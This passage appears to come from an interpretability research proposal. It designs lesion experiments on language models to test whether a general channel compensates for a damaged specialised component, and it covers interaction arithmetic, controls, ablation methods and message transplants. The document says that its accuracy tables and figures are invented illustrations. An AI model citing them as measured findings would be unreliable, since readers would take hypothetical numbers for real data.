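Researchers have already removed S and B together. Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers along with their backups, and found much more damage than they would expect from removing each group separately. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed pairs of heads that contribute to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found three heads that could substitute for one another. No published experiment seems to have removed S and G together, so the design below is a proposal and all its results are invented.

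1. Measure the intact network's accuracy on the task that S serves.
2. Remove S, G and B one at a time.
3. Remove each pair.
4. Remove all three.

As with the name movers and their backups, the interaction is the joint drop minus the two separate drops. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact network, 80% without S, 88% without G and 45% without both. The separate drops are 10 and 2 points, and the joint drop is 45, so the interaction is 45 − 10 − 2 = 33 points. Removing G lowers accuracy by 2 points when S is working and by 35 when S is missing, so the network hardly needs G for this task until it loses S.

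The table compares this network with three others. All four look the same if researchers remove only one part at a time.

| Parts removed | G compensates | B compensates | B sends its answer through G | Either G or B is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| S | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| G | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| B | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| G and B | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| S and G | 45 | 78 | 45 | 77 |
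| S and B | 79 | 50 | 46 | 78 |
| S, G and B | 44 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| *Interaction of S and G* | 33 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| *Interaction of S and B* | 0 | 29 | 33 | 1 |

In the second network, removing B lowers the score by 1 point when the network is intact and by 30 points once S has gone. Removing G lowers it by 2 points either way. We'd expect this pattern from a specialised backup that works without the general channel.

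The third network is the most likely to mislead researchers. Removing G does as much harm as in the first network, but G only delivers an answer that a specialised backup, B, has worked out. Removing B reveals this, because it does almost as much harm as removing G. Researchers who hadn't found B would probably attribute the recovery to general processing.

In the fourth network, G and B can each do the job alone. Neither pair shows much of an interaction, because one substitute is always left. Only removing all three parts exposes the compensation, which appears as a three-way interaction. If *D* is the drop in accuracy from a removal, this interaction is

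*D*(all three) − *D*(S and G) − *D*(S and B) − *D*(G and B) + *D*(S) + *D*(G) + *D*(B).

For the fourth network, this is 50 − 13 − 12 − 3 + 10 + 2 + 1 = 35 points. So a small interaction between S and G doesn't rule out general compensation unless researchers have also disabled the backups. It also provides no evidence about general processes that don't use the chosen channel.

The task should be one that the intact model can do without G. Multi-step questions are unsuitable because removing the J-space's contents already reduced Claude's accuracy on them to nearly zero, so removing S as well could hardly lower it further. Judging grammar probably qualifies, but simple sums would be a better test if the model can also do them without G, because a network could work out a sum by an unfamiliar method. All the parts also have to be in the same model, which could be one of the open models with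 a published J-space lens.

### Finding out what kind of help it is

The interaction shows that G matters more after S is lost, but not that G takes part in solving the problem or that it could do the same for other problems. Several further tests can provide evidence on those two points.

The most informative test is probably to fix G in advance and repeat the experiment with other sets specialised for arithmetic, grammar, physical reasoning and social reasoning. A backup for arithmetic should interact only with the arithmetic set, while a general channel should interact with several sets. If a different part compensates each time, the network has many backups, even if they work well together.

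After removing S, researchers can test the network on versions of the task it is unlikely to have practised. Writing a sum in words may not be different enough, because Kisako and colleagues found that models use nearly the same circuit for words and numerals. An invented rule would be better, such as a symbol that means "add the numbers, then subtract three". A narrow backup would probably fail on the new rule, while a general process should partly succeed. Failure after the damage is informative only if the intact network can follow the rule. Success is stronger evidence of a general process if the network then fails when G is also removed.

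Researchers could add a competing task by asking the model to remember several unrelated words while it answers, since the J-space can hold only a few unrelated ideas at once. Suppose this lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% in the intact network and from 80% to 60% in the network without S. The drop is 18 points larger after the damage, which suggests that the damaged network depends on something with limited capacity. If it relied on a backup with its own route, accuracy should fall much less. To control for the longer prompt, researchers could add the same number of irrelevant words without asking the model to remember them. This test doesn't require a second lesion, so a version of it might work with stroke patients.

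Reducing the signal from S in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their core neurons, is a good way to tell a backup from a counterweight, but it is less useful for identifying general processing. Information in the J-space sometimes settles suddenly on one idea, so help from G might switch on at a threshold. A specialised part could also have a threshold, so finding one would not be enough to identify general processing.

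A backup just after S could compensate almost immediately, while a calculation with several steps would need several layers. To test this, researchers could remove S and let only the next few layers respond, holding all later components at their activity from the intact run, then let more layers respond and measure how the recovery grows. Slow growth would be at most supporting evidence for general processing, because a series of backups or counterweights spread over many layers could also produce it.

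Having the network write down its intermediate results should help if it can work out the answer but has trouble storing those results. It should help most when both S and G are missing, because the text can then replace some of G's function. A backup that produces the whole answer at once should benefit less. But written steps can help any network with a hard problem, so the comparison has to include the intact network and the network without G.

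The table shows the results each explanation predicts. "B" stands for whichever part might duplicate, back up or oppose S. The table leaves out the case in which the network never needed S, since nothing would then have to compensate.

| Test | Duplicate information | Backup | Counterweight | General processing through G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove B, with and without S | Same harm both times | Much more harm without S | Helps the answer with S, little effect without it | Little harm either time |
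| Remove G, with and without S | Little difference | Little difference, unless B works through G | Little difference | Much more harm without S |
| Weaken S gradually | B's support stays the same | B's support grows | B's opposition shrinks | G's support grows, perhaps suddenly |
| Use a new format after removing S | Works only if B handles the format | Usually fails if B is narrow | No new ability | Partial success |
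| Add a competing task after removing S | Little extra harm | Little extra harm | Little extra harm | Large extra harm |
| Add written steps after removing S and G | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain | Larger gain |
| Remove other specialised sets | Different duplicates | Different backups | Often different counterweights | The same G compensates |

These are tendencies, and real networks may well combine several of the explanations. No single row would be convincing by itself. A result would be much more persuasive if G interacted with several specialised sets, the recovered ability extended to a new format, and a competing task removed most of that ability.

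### Controls

A network that has already lost S may be so fragile that any further damage ruins it. Researchers therefore need to compare G with random sets that harm the intact network and change the residual stream as much as G does. If removing G after S lowers the score by 35 points and removing a matched random set lowers it by 33, G is not special.

S also needs a matched substitute. Gong and colleagues compared the real name movers with other sets of heads whose removal did similar damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends the same kind of control after finding that its own ablation made a model drastically worse at predicting text. It proposes holding the overall loss of language ability constant while varying which parameters to remove, and also varying the amount of damage. In the combined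 experiment, that means checking whether G becomes equally important when something other than the loss of S lowers the network's score by 10 points.

#### Accuracy near its limits

Interactions can appear or disappear because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a task has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. If accuracy is 90% in the intact network, 30% without S, 60% without G and 25% without both, the interaction is 65 − 60 − 30 = −25 points. Removing S left accuracy only 5 points above chance, so removing G as well could do little further damage, and the negative interaction doesn't show that G and S interfere with each other. A weaker lesion of S would leave more room to measure G's contribution.

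It also helps to check whether the result depends on the scale. In the main example, accuracies of 90%, 80%, 88% and 45% have log odds of about 2.20, 1.39, 1.99 and −0.20. Separately, the two kinds of damage lower the log odds by 0.81 and 0.21, so without an interaction we'd expect the doubly damaged network to have log odds of about 1.18, or an accuracy of 77%. Its actual accuracy is far lower, so the interaction isn't just a product of measuring accuracy in percentage points, though logits would be a better measure than either scale.

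The experiment also needs many prompts, because the interaction combines four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. In the main example, the standard error of the interaction would be about 8 points with 100 separate prompts per condition and about 2.5 points with 1,000. An interaction of 33 points would be clear with either sample, but one of 10 points would need the larger one.

#### Different ways of removing a part

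The result should hold under zero, mean and resample ablation. If G matters only when researchers set S to zero, the cause may be the unnatural state this creates rather than the missing information. If the replacement activity comes from a prompt with a different answer, G might be helping to suppress that wrong answer rather than compute the missing one.

#### Whether G carries the missing information

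Activity in G after the loss of S isn't enough to show that G has taken over S's work. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Similarly, a channel could become active after a lesion because the problem is harder, as the multiple-demand network may in people with aphasia. Observation alone can also miss a component that matters. *Gotta Catch them all* describes a head that only ablation revealed, because none of six measures based on attention and output picked it out.

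Transplanting a message, as He and Wu did in their small models, would be a better test. Suppose a network without S works out 86 + 15 by adding 10 to get 96, storing that in G, and then adding 5. Researchers could run it on 66 + 13 as well, where the stored result would be 76, and copy that result into the first run. The answer should then be

- 101 if the network ignores what is in G;
- 79 if G carries the finished answer to the second sum;
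- 81 if G carries the intermediate result and another part adds the remaining 5.

An answer of 81 would be a hybrid, wrong for both sums, and random changes of the same size shouldn't produce it.

Repeating the transplant in the intact network would show whether this method is new. If the answer changes to 81 just as often when S is working, the network was already using G for the sum. If it changes mostly after the loss of S, the damage has made the network depend on the calculation. Even then, a specialised arithmetic process might be doing the calculation and writing its results into G, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other kinds of problem.
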